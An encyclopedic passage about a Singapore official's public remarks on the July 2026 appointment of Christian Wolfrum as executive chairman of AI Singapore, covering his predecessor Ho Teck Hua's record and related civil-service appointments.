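Chng spoke publicly about AI policy on 1 July 2026, when the Ministry of Digital Development and Information and the National Research Foundation announced a new executive chairman for AI Singapore. Christian Wolfrum, the provost of Nanyang Technological University, succeeded Ho Teck Hua, who had led the programme since it began in 2017. Under Ho, the programme completed more than 300 AI projects, trained nearly 500 Singaporean engineers and developed SEA-LION, a family of open-source language models for Southeast Asian languages, according to the ministry's *Appointment of New Executive Chairman of AI Singapore* (2026).

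In his statement, Chng thanked Ho for strengthening Singapore's competitiveness in AI and said Wolfrum's experience of building research ecosystems would be valuable as the programme evolved. He did not announce a new policy or say how AI Singapore should change. In the same announcement, Wolfrum said research without an effect on industry was incomplete, and that he wanted companies to build AI into the core of their products.

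Tan Chorh Chuan, the permanent secretary for national research and development, made a similar statement for the foundation. He was due to retire on 1 September and hand over to Ng Chad-Son, the head of the Defence Science and Technology Agency, according to the Public Service Division's *Permanent Secretary Retirement and Appointments* (2026) of 30 July. The notice did not change Chng's posts.
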